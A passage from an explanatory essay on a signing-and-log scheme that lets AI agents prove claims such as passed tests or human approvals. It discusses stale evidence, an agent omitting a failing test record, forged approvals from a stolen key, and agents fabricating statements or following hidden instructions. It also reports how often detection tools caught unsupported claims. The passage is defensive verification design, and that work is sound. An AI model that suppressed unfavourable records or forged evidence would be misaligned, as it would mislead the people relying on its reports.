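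A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence. With a limit of ten minutes, the payments agent would refuse the record from 9:00. But the limit wouldn't help if the tests had passed at 9:24 and failed at 9:25. If the claim is about a file the receiver has, the receiver can do a better check by computing the file's hash itself and comparing it with the one in the claim.

Ghosh proposes a fix for a later version. In each message, the signing service would state the number of the agent's latest record, and the agent would have to include every record from the claimed event up to that number. If record 12 showed the tests passing and record 15 showed them failing, the agent could not leave out record 15 without creating a visible gap. Each extra record would add about a kilobyte, so this would work best soon after the event. The fix would also miss a failure in another agent's test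 run.

A related problem in published claims is that a recent check can make old evidence look new. Chen (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, addresses this by recording the date the evidence covers separately from the date of checking.

### Who runs the signing service

Anyone who controls the signing service can forge everything the payments agent relies on. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the grants and the root of the log, so anyone who stole it could forge Alice's approval and the records supporting it. Witnesses would make a forged log easier to detect, but they don't sign messages or grants.

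Within one company, this is often an acceptable risk. The company wants protection from an agent that makes things up or follows a hidden instruction, and it can run the signing service where the agents can't reach it. The company then has to protect one small program instead of every model and prompt.

The protection is much weaker when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the service agent belongs to a seller on an online marketplace, the payments agent belongs to the marketplace, and the seller runs the signing service. A dishonest seller can write any record it likes. The marketplace then learns only that the seller stands by its own records, which is close to what an ordinary signature would have shown.

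*Notarized Agents* deals with this by having the outside service sign the record. When the service agent fetched order 81, `api.example.com` would sign a receipt that neither the agent nor the company running it could forge. But Figuera encrypted these receipts so that only the agent's owner can read them, so the payments agent could use them only if the owner shared their contents. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and in mid-2026 none did. PCM needs no cooperation from `api.example.com`, which makes it easier to adopt but leaves the company that runs the signing service in charge of the evidence.

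Special hardware might also help. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* uses a protected part of a processor to produce a signed statement of which code ran. A signing service could run the same way, so the marketplace could confirm that the seller had not changed the code. The seller could still feed false results into the unchanged code.

### Claims that a log cannot prove

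PCM has only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a web address, and that it wrote a file. "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday" fits none of these. PCM could prove that the logistics agent visited Supplier B's website, but no log can record a delivery that hasn't happened. PCM also has no field for the sales desk's 70%. "Unproven" describes the evidence for a claim and doesn't mean the claim is unlikely.

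An agent can't easily pass on a claim that another agent has proven. It can make PCM claims only about its own activity, so the payments agent can't tell an accounting agent "the service agent's tests passed" and attach the original records. It could forward the service agent's whole message, but that message names the payments agent as the receiver. Under PCM's rules, the accounting agent could therefore examine the message in an audit but must not act on the result.

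Other systems try to check a wider range of statements. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, sorts an agent's claims by how the agent could know them. "Alice sent you three emails" reports what a tool returned, so software can compare it with a signed record of the tool's output. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference that software can't confirm, so Basu's system labels it as an inference and lets the reader judge it.

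More advanced cryptography doesn't solve this. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing how. As Basu points out, a model can run exactly as it should and make something up, and the proof would still be valid.

Checking ordinary sentences also causes more false alarms than checking fixed claims. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) compared what agents wrote with signed records of their tool calls. In 60 live tests, the software caught 25 of 26 unsupported statements but also flagged 13 of 34 supported ones. Basu reported a false alarm rate of 4%, but on artificial examples in which the model had labeled its own claims.

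Developers could add more types of claim that a fixed rule can check. For example, the World Bank's Proof-Carrying Numbers compares each figure in a text with the source data under a set policy, which can specify whether "about 3%" is acceptable for 3.0%. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) covers finished work that is harder to judge. It breaks the work into claims, runs a check on each where it can, and lists any it could not settle. In one case, it kept a working example that showed a program breaking its stated requirements, even though the program had passed the official test.

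For the bicycle factory, the most useful evidence would come from Supplier B's own records, such as how many brakes are on its shelves. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from the research center CCTI, describes almost the same situation, in which a manufacturer's agent has to judge a new supplier's claims about its production and finances. CCTI wants suppliers to be able to prove such claims without revealing the confidential data behind them. Such a proof could confirm that Supplier B had 400 brakes in stock on Monday, but the factory would still need the sales desk's forecast to plan for Friday.
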